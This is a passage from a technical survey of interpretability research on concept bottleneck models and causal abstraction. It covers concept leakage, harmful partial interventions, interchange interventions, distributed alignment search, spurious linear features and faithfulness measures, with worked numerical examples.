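Systematic labelling errors can occur even with pictures from the task itself. If a detector reports a boat whenever it sees water, the "boat" score will learn to respond to water. Random errors do much less damage, since they tend to cancel out over many pictures. With $\tilde{c}_k$ the automatic label for concept $k$, $c_k$ the true one and $a_j$ an activation, Schmalwasser and colleagues showed that training on imperfect labels still finds the best concept scores if

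$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c}_k - c_k)\,a_j\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and } j$$

They propose ranking annotators by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations. Grounding DINO ranks best by this criterion, with an average correlation of 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. But the model trained on Grounding DINO's labels did worst under the fixed rule, so these small differences are a poor basis for choosing an annotator. The artificial pictures are an unusually hard test for tools trained on photographs, so the errors may be smaller on ordinary images.

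Wrong scores and leaky scores are separate problems. The model in the first row of the table has perfect concept accuracy, yet one leakage measure indicates that its label predictor uses information beyond the concepts. The fixed rule cannot use leaked information, but it gives wrong answers when the scores are wrong.

### Does the score depend on the right part of the image?

The saliency maps of Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that scores for a bird's wings or legs depend on other parts of the picture, but such maps are not conclusive. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, instead changed the picture and measured how the score responded. They covered the body part that a concept describes and computed the average change over all $k$ concepts:

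$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left|\,g(M_j(x))_j - g(x)_j\right|$$

Here $g(x)_j$ is the score for concept $j$, and $M_j(x)$ is the picture with the part relevant to that concept covered. They then covered parts that belong to unrelated concepts and measured the change again.

On the bird dataset, covering the relevant part changed a concept's score by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail's colour when the tail was hidden. For a label-free model, the changes were 0.053 and 0.052. The gap was wider on photographs of everyday scenes, where the changes were 0.144 and 0.095.

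Correlated concepts help explain this. If every red fruit in the training data is round, an encoder can predict "red" from the shape. To remove such correlations, Raman and colleagues also used artificial pictures in which each position held a triangle or a square, independently of the others. All their models predicted these concepts perfectly. But when the researchers searched for the most disruptive change to pixels outside a concept's position, its score shifted by an average of at least 0.4 in every model and more than 0.9 in seven-layer models. Greater depth made the problem worse even when the number of weights stayed the same.

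The changes found by search are unlike anything in ordinary pictures. In the milder covering test, covering the relevant shape changed a seven-layer model's scores by 0.500, while covering an unrelated one changed them by 0.052, so the model relied mainly on the right place. The bird result is more worrying because, in the same test, the scores depended almost as much on unrelated parts.

Training on more varied combinations of concepts made scores more consistent across pictures with the same concept value. Adversarial training, which exposes the model to disruptive changes, did not solve the problem.

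Raman and colleagues distinguish this from leakage. A tail score that depends on the head may contain no extra information about the species, but it still misleads a reader who takes it as evidence about the tail.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for leakage is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it, which produces hard concepts. Rounding turns both 0.9 and 0.7 into 1, so the two species with yellow crowns become indistinguishable. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data whose concepts reveal nothing about the answer. Accuracy was high with graded scores and fell to about 50 percent with hard ones, as it should.

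Rounding discards the encoder's uncertainty along with leaked information. Some information can still leak through, because many yes-or-no values can together form a code. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about simple images than one might expect.

With independent training, the label predictor learns only from true concept values, so it cannot learn a threshold of 0.8. The score may still contain extra information, but the predictor has not learned to use it. Parisini and colleagues consider leakage impossible by definition when a model combines independent training with hard concepts.

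This protection can greatly reduce accuracy. In a test by Moreau and colleagues on 15 bird species, an independent model reached 66.2 percent, compared with 91.3 percent for a network without a bottleneck. On news articles, with 195 concepts for only four categories, the independent model reached 97.3 percent and the network without a bottleneck reached 98.5 percent.

Using fewer concepts per decision (sparsity) makes it harder to reconstruct the activations from many scores, and measures such as NCC let researchers compare models' sparsity. But a single score can still leak, as in the knee models with only one concept. A mild penalty on the label predictor's weights doesn't prevent leakage either, since Schmalwasser and colleagues used one in their experiments with random directions.

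Other methods penalise leakage during training. Almudévar and colleagues pull the logit $z_j$ of each concept towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, with a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_j \big(z_j - 3(2c_j - 1)\big)^2$$

The scores 0.9 and 0.7 correspond to logits of about 2.2 and 0.85, which add 0.6 and 4.6 to this sum. The penalty therefore pushes both species towards the same score. On the shape-naming task, the strongest version reduced accuracy from 99.9 to 24.9 percent, as intended, because the concepts do not determine the shape. On birds, it reduced accuracy from 77.6 to 73.5 percent but removed only part of the small amount of leakage there.

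Moreau and colleagues turn CTL into a loss by squaring the difference between the two information terms, divided by $H(y)$. In the news task, the typical score for "athletic performance" initially differed between articles on food, music and technology, although the concept should be equally irrelevant to all three. These differences nearly disappeared during training. The loss reduced average task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy from 98.18 to 97.97 percent. Leakage between concepts also fell, although the loss does not target it.

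The researchers also replaced the linear label predictor with one that learns a curve for each pair of concept and class. A label predictor that is too simple for the task encourages leakage, because the encoder can compensate by putting extra information in the concept scores. The full method reached 79.3 percent accuracy on the 15 bird species, 13 points more than independent training, but it predicted the concepts less accurately. On the news articles, it was the only one of four methods whose accuracy kept rising as the researchers corrected more concepts. The independent model's accuracy rose at first and then fell slightly.

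### The case for harmless leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga starts from these problems and argues that a model with an incomplete list of concepts needs some leakage to be accurate. In the yellow-crown example, the leakage is harmful because it is in the number that a user overwrites. Suppose instead that the crown's score is 0.9 for both species, and a separate unnamed number is 1 for A and 0 for B. A user can then set the crown's score to 1 without affecting the answer.

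Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the unnamed part $R$ to contain the information about the answer $Y$ that the input $X$ provides and the concepts $C$ lack:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

Localisation requires what each concept reveals about the answer to stay in that concept's own score. For a model with one side channel, this means

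$$I(Y; \hat{C}_i \mid R, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

where $\hat{C}_i$ is the score for concept $i$ and the subscript $-i$ stands for all the other concepts.

The experiments show that corrections can work despite leakage. Concept embedding models and models with a small side channel respond to corrections about as well as strict models, or better. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that other leaky models barely respond when the concepts are incomplete. Training with the added loss on fully corrected concepts fixed this in the cases tested. The overlap with a strict model's five largest weights for a species was 2.0 without that loss and 4.3 with it.

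But a good response to corrections is weak evidence that a model's own concept scores are accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga also trained an ordinary network with no concept loss, overwriting 22 of its neurons with true concept values during training. The network learned to respond to corrections, but its own values for those neurons ranked a bird with the concept above one without it only 81 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent for models trained on the concepts. A correction replaces the encoder's value with the true one, so it tests how the label predictor uses the true value and not whether the value a user sees in an explanation is accurate.

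*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a position in between. It accepts well-controlled leakage about the answer when concepts are incomplete, but considers leakage between concepts always undesirable. The side-channel experiments fit its view of leakage about the answer, since the useful information in them is about the answer and is kept separate from the concept scores.

### When a correction makes the answer worse

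People rarely check every concept, so a model should also improve when they correct only a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, tested this, with Espinosa Zarlenga as a co-author. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts $S$ as the resulting change in the average loss on the answer:

$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_\varnothing$$

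Here $\mathcal{R}_S$ is the loss after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $\mathcal{R}_\varnothing$ is the loss before any correction. A positive value means that the corrections made the answers worse.

Verghese and colleagues proved that this harm can be arbitrarily large even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The two conditions describe what information the model stores, but not how the label predictor's output changes when one part changes and the rest stays fixed. Suppose the right answer is 10, and a concept adds 4 to the prediction when it is present. The encoder misses the concept, but the side channel has learned to compensate by supplying the full 10. If a user corrects the concept, the prediction rises to 14.

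They then trained models with a side channel on the bird dataset, using 80 different sets of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With the loss on fully corrected concepts, correcting all 50 improved the average result. But in 91.2 percent of the orders, the loss at some point rose above its level before any correction. Harm was more common when the concepts explained less about the species.

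To reduce it, Verghese and colleagues added a loss that penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse:

$$L_{\mathrm{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big]$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the loss on one example after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. Both $S$ and $i$ are drawn at random during training. The share of correction orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4 percent, and accuracy stayed at about 78 percent.

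The 91.2 percent figure overstates the problem because it counts any increase in the average loss, however small. The largest increases averaged 0.0054, and the new loss reduced that average to 0.0004. The effect on individual birds may still be much larger than the average. The corrections also followed random orders, while a real user would probably start with the concepts that seem most doubtful.

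The experiment doesn't show how much of this harm comes from leakage, because all the bird models had a side channel. Correcting a concept can also make a strict model's prediction worse. Suppose the model predicts $3 + 2c_1 - 2c_2$, and both concepts are present but the encoder scores each as 0. The prediction is 3, which is right. Correcting only $c_1$ changes it to 5, and correcting $c_2$ as well brings it back to 3. So a harmful correction doesn't prove leakage, and a model that predicts well once every concept has been corrected may still predict worse when only some have been.

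## Testing whether the network uses a concept

A concept bottleneck model has a score for each concept, which a researcher can overwrite to see how the output changes. An ordinary network has no such scores, so the claim that it recognises ducks by their webbed feet and flat bills needs a different test. In causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and others have applied to neural networks, a researcher writes the claim as a small program and checks whether the network responds to internal changes as the program would.

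### A causal model as a hypothesis

The program is a causal model, which consists of variables and a rule for computing each one from others. The model for ducks has one variable for webbed feet, one for a flat bill and one for the answer, which is "duck" if both concepts are present. The researcher matches each concept to a place in the network, such as a group of neurons, and specifies how activations there translate into "present" or "absent". The causal model $\mathcal{A}$ is an abstraction of the network $G$ if

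$$\tau\big(G_i(x)\big) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega(i)}(x)$$

for every input $x$ and every permitted intervention $i$. Here $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the variables, and $\omega(i)$ is the change to the causal model that corresponds to $i$. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same state as making the corresponding change in the causal model.

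*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that needs two neurons to represent one concept. The network receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs show the same relation, "equal" or "different". Its first layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ for the first pair. Both neurons are zero only if $x_1 = x_2$, so together they represent "the first pair is equal", but neither does alone.

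### Swapping a concept between two inputs

Researchers test a causal model with interchange interventions, which apply activation patching to the place in the network matched to a concept. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with addition. The hypothesis is that the network computes a carry, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more. The base input is 17 + 25 and the counterfactual input is 30 + 47.

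1. Run the causal model on the counterfactual input and record the carry, which is 0.
2. Run the causal model on the base input with the carry fixed at 0. The tens digit becomes 3 instead of 4, so the causal model predicts 32.
3. In the network, patch the activation at the place matched to the carry from the counterfactual run into the base run.
4. Count a match if the network outputs 32.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of matches over $n$ pairs of base inputs $x$ and counterfactual inputs $x'$:

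$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,x')} \mathbf{1}\Big[\,G\big(x \mid M \leftarrow M(x')\big) = \mathcal{A}\big(x \mid C \leftarrow C(x')\big)\Big]$$

$C$ is the concept, $M$ is the place matched to it, and the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a researcher matches "webbed feet" to a neuron that is in fact active only if a bird has both webbed feet and a flat bill. Suppose also that the network answers "duck" whenever this neuron is active. The network then classifies every bird as the causal model does. The table shows what happens when the researcher patches the neuron in four pairs.

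| Base bird | Counterfactual bird | Causal model predicts | Network answers | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet, flat bill | Unwebbed feet, flat bill | Not a duck | Not a duck | Yes |
| Unwebbed feet, flat bill | Webbed feet, flat bill | Duck | Duck | Yes |
| Webbed feet, pointed bill | Unwebbed feet, flat bill | Not a duck | Not a duck | Yes |
| Unwebbed feet, flat bill | Webbed feet, pointed bill | Duck | Not a duck | No |

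The IIA is 3/4. In the last pair, the base bird should gain webbed feet and keep its flat bill, but the neuron also carries over the source bird's lack of a flat bill. The first three pairs alone would have given a wrong label a perfect score, so the test needs pairs that separate the concept from others.

### Learning the match

Concepts in trained networks often do not line up with individual neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers found no sets of neurons that matched the causal model in a network trained on the two-pairs task. The researchers did find a match after rotating the activation space, which means describing it with a new set of perpendicular directions.

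Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns these directions. Let the rows of a matrix $R$ be $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, and let $h$ and $h'$ be a layer's activations on the base and counterfactual inputs. DAS replaces only the part of $h$ that lies along these directions:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + R^\top (R h' - R h)$$

Suppose a concept is encoded in the sum of two neurons' activations and another property in their difference. The base activations are (3, 1) and the counterfactual ones are (2, 4). Replacing the base's component along the direction (1, 1) with the counterfactual's gives (4, 2), which has the counterfactual's sum, 6, and the base's difference, 2. Patching either neuron alone would change both the sum and the difference.

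DAS starts from random directions and adjusts them by gradient descent until the patched network gives the outputs the causal model predicts. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses the layer and the number of directions, then measures IIA on pairs that DAS did not train on.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used DAS to follow a calculation through the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, which they had trained to add three numbers. Up to layer 4, they could locate each number separately, but in layer 11 they could locate only the total. In the layers between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other partial sums, but no partial sum fitted all inputs, so the network may handle different inputs differently. A causal model whose only intermediate variable is the total had a perfect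 IIA in every layer, because it specifies almost nothing about the intermediate steps. A high IIA is therefore more informative for a detailed hypothesis than for a vague one.

### Comparing methods on known variables

Besides its track for circuits, MIB has a causal variable track, which compares methods for locating a variable in a language model. The tasks are multiple-choice questions about colours, easy science questions, two-digit addition, indirect object identification, and questions about a city's country, continent and language.

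In the multiple-choice task, well-chosen pairs of questions separate two variables, the position of the correct answer and its letter. Suppose the options are labeled A, B, C and D in the base question and K, L, M and N in the counterfactual question, where the second option is correct. Swapping in the position from the counterfactual should make the network output "B", while swapping in the letter should make it output "L".

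Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with methods that learn which parts of an activation to swap. These parts can be the activation's individual numbers, its principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or SAE features. The simplest baseline swaps the entire activation. The table shows the IIA in the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B for three of the variables.

| What the method swaps | Position of the answer | Continent of a city | Carry in addition |
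|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions (DAS) | 91% | 83% | 65% |
| Selected individual numbers | 73% | 80% | 58% |
| Selected principal components | 74% | 74% | 56% |
| Selected SAE features | 65% | 72% | 55% |
| Entire activation | 68% | 62% | 45% |

A useless swap can still score above zero because some pairs require no change in the output. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) used random directions and measured scores of 33 percent for the position and 26 percent for the carry.

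DAS did best overall, as expected, since it is the only method that learns its directions from the causal model's predictions. SAE features were no better than the activation's individual numbers, although researchers train SAEs to find more meaningful units. These results cover only inputs that the language model answers correctly, so they don't show whether the causal models also explain its mistakes.

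No method located the carry well. On Gemma-2-2B, DAS reached only 35 percent in its best layer. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the networks may not compute a carry, or may encode it in a way that linear directions cannot capture. The second possibility is a reason to try a more flexible match, but allowing more flexibility can make the test meaningless.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

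The definition of causal abstraction does not require the match to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if an infinite one, as texts and digital images do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
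- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition allows a flexible map to work like a lookup table. Each activation identifies the input that produced it, so an activation with one part swapped can identify both the base and the counterfactual input. The map can then turn this combination into an activation that makes the network output the algorithm's answer. This gives a perfect IIA because the map itself carries out the algorithm's computation. The proof covers interventions that use values from real inputs, which are the ones researchers normally test.

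Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. On the two-pairs task, linear maps scored much worse in the third layer of a small network than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network keeps the two equalities. Non-linear maps scored almost perfectly in all three layers, so their scores gave no such evidence about location. The most complex map scored over 80 percent even on a network with random, untrained weights. One algorithm, which copies the first object before computing the answer, stayed near 50 percent with every map, probably because the maps were still too small.

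For indirect object identification, the algorithm had one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues matched it to Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. Non-linear maps reached nearly perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. The maps also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover such cases, because its proof assumes that the network solves the task.

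One reply is to allow only linear maps. For the largest Pythia model, linear maps scored well only after the model had learned the task, as they should in a good test. But Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal argument for preferring linear maps, and that these sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also learn part of the task. A linear map would also miss any variable that a network encodes non-linearly, as small recurrent networks do when they memorise sequences. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such variable in a pretrained large language model. They accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps are allowed, and they propose judging this choice by how well the resulting explanations generalise and predict.

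A second reply is to test the match on inputs unlike those used to find it. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't show that the map can be learned from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the new names. Linear matches can also fail such a test. Muratore and Mathis learned directions for the position of the right answer from questions with one kind of label, then relabelled the options with digits in the base question only. The swap worked in fewer than half of the pairs, although the model answered 95 percent of digit-labelled questions correctly. The model must therefore rely partly on something other than these directions when it answers digit-labelled questions.

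The experiments also suggest repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network as an easy control. If the score is just as high, it reflects the power of the map rather than anything the network has learned.

### When a linear match is spurious

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that even a linear map can join two unrelated directions into a feature that passes the test.

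Suppose a layer contains two numbers, $g$ and $v$. The first, $g$, is −1 if a sentence is about a man and 1 if it is about a woman, and no later layer uses it. The second, $v$, makes the next verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive. All the sentences have singular subjects, so $v$ is always −1. A researcher tests the false hypothesis that women take plural verbs. A linear map can read the supposed feature from $g$ and add twice any change in $g$ to $v$. Swapping the feature from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then raises $g$ by 2 and $v$ by 4. This makes $v$ 3, so the network outputs "are", as the hypothesis predicts. The reverse swap lowers $v$ to −5, so the network outputs "is". The IIA is perfect, although the network never uses gender to choose the verb.

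Sutter and colleagues found such a spurious feature in Pythia-1B, using maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. DAS in its usual form reads and writes along the same directions, which makes these features harder to produce, but Sutter and colleagues proved that rotations can also produce them under stricter conditions.

The same kind of map located the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, where ordinary DAS had largely failed. Several results indicate that this success was spurious too. Removing the two dimensions the map found lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, about as much as removing random dimensions did. Changing the supposed carry could also shift sums by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would not do. The ablation alone is not conclusive, because other components might have compensated for the removed dimensions. Still, ablation helps to show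 whether the network normally depends on a direction, whereas a high IIA shows only that changing the direction can control the output.

### How many interventions a claim needs

A score from a few pairs may also be luck. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a fidelity score as an estimate of an average over all the inputs and interventions that a claim covers. If a researcher fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true average with probability at least $1 - \delta$ when

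$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

At 95 percent confidence, a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires 738 tests, and a margin of 1 point requires 18,445. With the four pairs of birds, the margin would be 68 points.

The formula no longer holds if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. Asiaee therefore recommends confidence sequences, which give a range after every test and remain valid however often the researcher checks. A version that adapts to how much the scores vary needs far fewer tests than a simpler one. For a compressed classifier of handwritten digits, the adaptive version took 64 tests to certify that the classifier agreed with the original under at least 90 percent of interventions, while the simpler version took 1,141. For a 13-head circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the adaptive version took 102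 tests and the simpler one 1,875 to certify that patching in the circuit recovers at least 90 percent of the model's normal behaviour.

The result also depends on which interventions the claim covers. The compressed classifier kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. When each of these had a 10 percent chance of taking its value from another image, the classifier's output matched the original's 99 percent of the time. When the chance was 50 percent, the outputs matched 69 percent of the time. Anyone claiming high fidelity therefore has to state how severe the interventions were. Running more tests makes the estimate more precise but cannot correct a bad hypothesis, so researchers could certify a spurious feature with high confidence.

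### What agreement on outputs leaves unchecked

The formal definition compares all the variables of the causal model with the network, while IIA compares only the outputs. Muratore and Mathis point out that the score never uses the causal model's inner variables or the connections between them. Two algorithms that predict the same outputs after every swap receive the same IIA, even if they work differently inside. For example, a network might find the right option by selecting the one that fits the question or by ruling out those that don't. If swapping the position has the same effect in both cases, the test cannot distinguish the two methods.

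Their own method needs no hypothesis about the network's algorithm. The researcher lists the possible answers and states how a swap should change the network's choice. For instance, the network should choose the option in the same position as the counterfactual's answer. The method pairs inputs at random and computes the target outputs from the network's own probabilities. In the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 91 percent for the position of the answer and 64 percent for the carry, almost the same as DAS. With equal data and training, the two methods performed about equally well on the position task. A high score is therefore evidence that part of the network controls the answer in a particular way, but not that the network follows the algorithm the researcher had in mind.

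Using the network's own answers also lets researchers study its mistakes. Muratore and Mathis trained directions on science questions, of which Gemma-2-2B answers about 80 percent correctly. In the 111 test pairs where the model had answered the counterfactual question wrongly, swapping the directions learned from its own probabilities transferred the wrong answer 85.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.1 percent for directions learned from the correct answers. Muratore and Mathis caution that other directions might also work, and that theirs may change the answer through a pathway unrelated to the concept.

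### Do discovered concepts reproduce the output?

Interchange interventions test one proposed concept at a time. For image classifiers, many methods instead discover a whole set of concepts automatically and give each one an importance for each class. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, ask whether a reader could work out the classifier's output from such an explanation. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), predicts the logit of class $i$ with a plain weighted sum:

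$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, c_{i,k}(x)$$

Here $c_{i,k}(x)$ is how strongly concept $k$ is present in image $x$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance for the class. SURF then compares the predicted logits with the real ones, and the predicted probabilities $\hat{p}_i$ with the real ones, $p_i$. The error in the probabilities, averaged over all images, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat{p}_i|$$

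If the classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the explanation gives 0.7, 0.05 and 0.25, the error is 0.15, even though both give the first class the highest probability.

Earlier measures fed the concepts through a more complicated function, often including part of the original network, so a good score did not mean a person could follow the explanation. Some also ignored the concepts' importances. To test the measures, Kumar and Ahuja built a perfect explanation from the weights of a classifier's last layer and then randomised its importances. One earlier measure still gave it a perfect score, while SURF's probability error rose from 0 to 0.862. The randomised explanation still predicted the classifier's top answer for 97.5 percent of the images, so agreement on the top answer is a weak test.

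Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven discovery methods on a classifier with about 100 object categories, using five concepts per class, and judged none of the methods faithful. SAEs did best, with a probability error of 0.195. HU-MCD, which represents each concept by several directions, matched the classifier's top answer 99.7 percent of the time but had an error of 0.384. CRAFT, which finds concepts by splitting activations into non-negative parts, matched the top answer 90.6 percent of the time and had an error of 0.878. Adding concepts consistently improved only HU-MCD and a related method, and their gains levelled off.

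An explanation can have the right concepts and still score poorly, as the perfect explanation with random importances did. This can also happen with methods whose importances were not designed as weights in a sum. SURF applies only to a classifier's last layer, where the real computation is a weighted sum. It compares outputs on unchanged images, so it cannot show how the network would respond if a concept changed.

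## Using circuits to test a concept-level explanation

An explanation that names "webbed feet" as a reason is correct only if the concept's score affects the answer as stated and the score responds to webbed feet. Overwriting the score tests the first condition. Testing the second requires examining how the concept encoder computes the score, which circuit methods can trace.

### A bird on the water

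Suppose a concept bottleneck model judges how strongly a photograph suggests a water bird. Three units in its concept encoder respond to the bird's feet ($a$), a water background ($w$) and the bill ($b$). The model computes

$$c_1 = 0.3a + 0.7w, \qquad c_2 = b, \qquad y = 2c_1 + c_2$$

The designers named $c_1$ "webbed feet" and $c_2$ "long bill". In one photograph all three units are 1, so both scores are 1 and the answer $y$ is 3. An encoder could learn such a rule if nearly every bird with webbed feet in its training photographs was on water.

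According to the explanation, webbed feet contribute 2 to the answer, and setting $c_1$ to 0 does lower $y$ by 2. But removing only the feet from the picture lowers $c_1$ to 0.7 and $y$ to 2.4, a drop of 0.6. Removing only the water lowers $c_1$ to 0.3 and $y$ to 1.6, a drop of 1.4. The explanation gives the correct contribution for $c_1$ but mislabels it as webbed feet, when it responds more to the water.

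The model could also use the water directly. If a bypass adds $0.5w$ to the answer, $y$ becomes 3.5 and removing the water lowers $y$ by 1.9. The concept scores account for 1.4 of this drop. The table shows how each change affects $y$.

| Change | Prediction | Without the bypass | With the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set "webbed feet" to 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Remove the feet | −2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Remove the water | 0 | −1.4 | −1.9 |
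| Remove the bill | −1 | −1 | −1 |

*Measuring What Matters* draws the same distinction between correcting a concept's predicted score and editing the input so that the concept appears or disappears. The two changes should have the same effect if the score depends only on that concept and no information about the concept bypasses the score.

### The test in five steps

In a real network nobody knows the formula for $c_1$, so a researcher has to work it out from experiments:

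1. Write down what the explanation predicts: how far the answer should move when each score changes, which properties of the input should move each score, and which should not. Set a tolerance in advance.
2. Find the circuit that produces the concept score, using that score as the metric.
3. Change one property of the input at a time to see which ones drive the circuit.
4. Look for paths to the answer that bypass the concepts.
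5. Compare the observed effects with the predictions and with the effects of random changes.

Circuit searches usually measure effects on a logit of the final answer. For step 2, the metric is the score $\hat{c}_j$ of the concept in question, so the effect of a component $M$ is

$$\hat{c}_j(x) - \hat{c}_j\big(x \mid M \leftarrow M(x')\big)$$

Suppose the counterfactual input $x'$ shows a short-billed land bird in a forest, so $a$, $w$ and $b$ are all 0. Patching $w$ then lowers "webbed feet" by 0.7, patching $a$ lowers it by 0.3, and patching $b$ has no effect, so the circuit consists of $a$ and $w$. If the encoder outputs probabilities, the concept's logit is a better metric.

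This search finds the units but does not show what they respond to, since the two pictures differ in both feet and background. Step 3 therefore needs pairs that differ in one property, such as the same bird on water and on grass. High concept accuracy is no substitute for such pairs. Raman and colleagues proved that an encoder can predict a concept well from other concepts alone. Suppose it knows $s$ other concepts that each have a telltale value with probability at least $\beta$, and that each telltale value reveals the target concept with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Then some encoder that uses only those other concepts has an error of at most

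$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.5$ and five other concepts, the bound is about 0.08, so an encoder could be correct about 92 percent of the time without using any input from the feet.

For step 4, let $x'$ be the photograph without the water. The part of the effect that passes through the concept scores is

$$Y(x) - Y\big(x \mid \hat{c} \leftarrow \hat{c}(x')\big)$$

and the part that bypasses them is

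$$Y(x) - Y\big(x' \mid \hat{c} \leftarrow \hat{c}(x)\big)$$

In the second expression, the network receives the picture without water but keeps the scores it computed from the picture with water. In the example, the first quantity is $3.5 - 2.1 = 1.4$ and the second is $3.5 - 3 = 0.5$. They add up to the total of 1.9 because the answer is a plain sum, but in a nonlinear network they may not add up to the total. A strict bottleneck has no bypass by design, but models with side channels or concept embeddings have one.

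Step 5 should also include changes that ought to have no effect. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) includes such a test for language models that have to choose between the right answer and a tempting shortcut. The researchers take an activation from a prompt that states a constraint explicitly and patch it into two other prompts, one where the constraint applies and one without it. Where the constraint applies, the patch must shift the balance towards the right answer by more than 1 nat (a factor of about 2.7 in the odds). Without the constraint, the shift may be at most 1 nat in either direction. The researchers set this threshold before the experiment and also shuffled the source prompts as a control.

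This five-step sequence is inferred from separate lines of research and is not an established protocol. Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no study that runs circuit discovery inside a trained concept bottleneck model, although one may have been published elsewhere. The table shows which steps researchers have carried out on such models.

| Step | Status for concept bottleneck models |
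|---|---|
| 1. Predict the effect of changing a score | Published |
| 2. Find the circuit behind a score | Inferred from work on other networks |
| 3. Find the properties that drive a score | Published, mostly by covering parts of pictures |
| 4. Find paths around the concepts | Published with probes, inferred with patching |
| 5. Compare with random changes | Published for regions of a picture, inferred for components |

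### Which network to patch

These steps test a bottleneck model that makes its own predictions. Researchers also fit bottleneck models to existing networks. De Santis and colleagues, for instance, asked whether Mechanistic CBM could serve as an interpretable approximation of the original network. Testing only the bottleneck can then give the wrong answer about the original network.

Suppose the original network computes $2w + b$, while the bottleneck fitted to it computes $2c_1 + c_2$ with $c_1 = a$ and $c_2 = b$. If webbed feet and water always occur together in the data, the two models always give the same output on it. The bottleneck also passes the whole test, since its "webbed feet" score depends on the feet and not on the water. The explanation is therefore true of the bottleneck, but it is false of the original network, whose output stays the same when the feet are removed and falls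 by 2 when the water is removed.

The researcher therefore has to patch the original network. In a post-hoc bottleneck, each concept has a direction $v$ in the activations $h$ of the original network, so it is possible to remove the concept just before that network's own final layer:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

If the explanation holds, the original answer should change by the amount the bottleneck predicts. Steps 2 and 3 still matter, because $v$ may encode water if the example pictures for "webbed feet" showed birds on lakes. With Mechanistic CBM, a mismatch after ablating the SAE feature behind a concept would be ambiguous, because the newly trained score can differ from the feature. In either case, any part of the original answer that depends on activations outside the concept directions counts as a bypass.

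### What audits of bird models found

The closest published match to steps 3 to 5, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026), uses no circuits. It examines models trained on the standard bird dataset. To look for a bypass, it compares a model's accuracy with that of a linear probe trained to predict the species from the model's concept scores. A concept embedding model identified 76.9 percent of the birds, and the probe identified 69.7 percent. With concept labels for each photograph instead of each species, the model reached 67.5 percent and the probe 52.2 percent. A probe on the model's concept vectors, which users do not see, recovered nearly all of the difference in accuracy.

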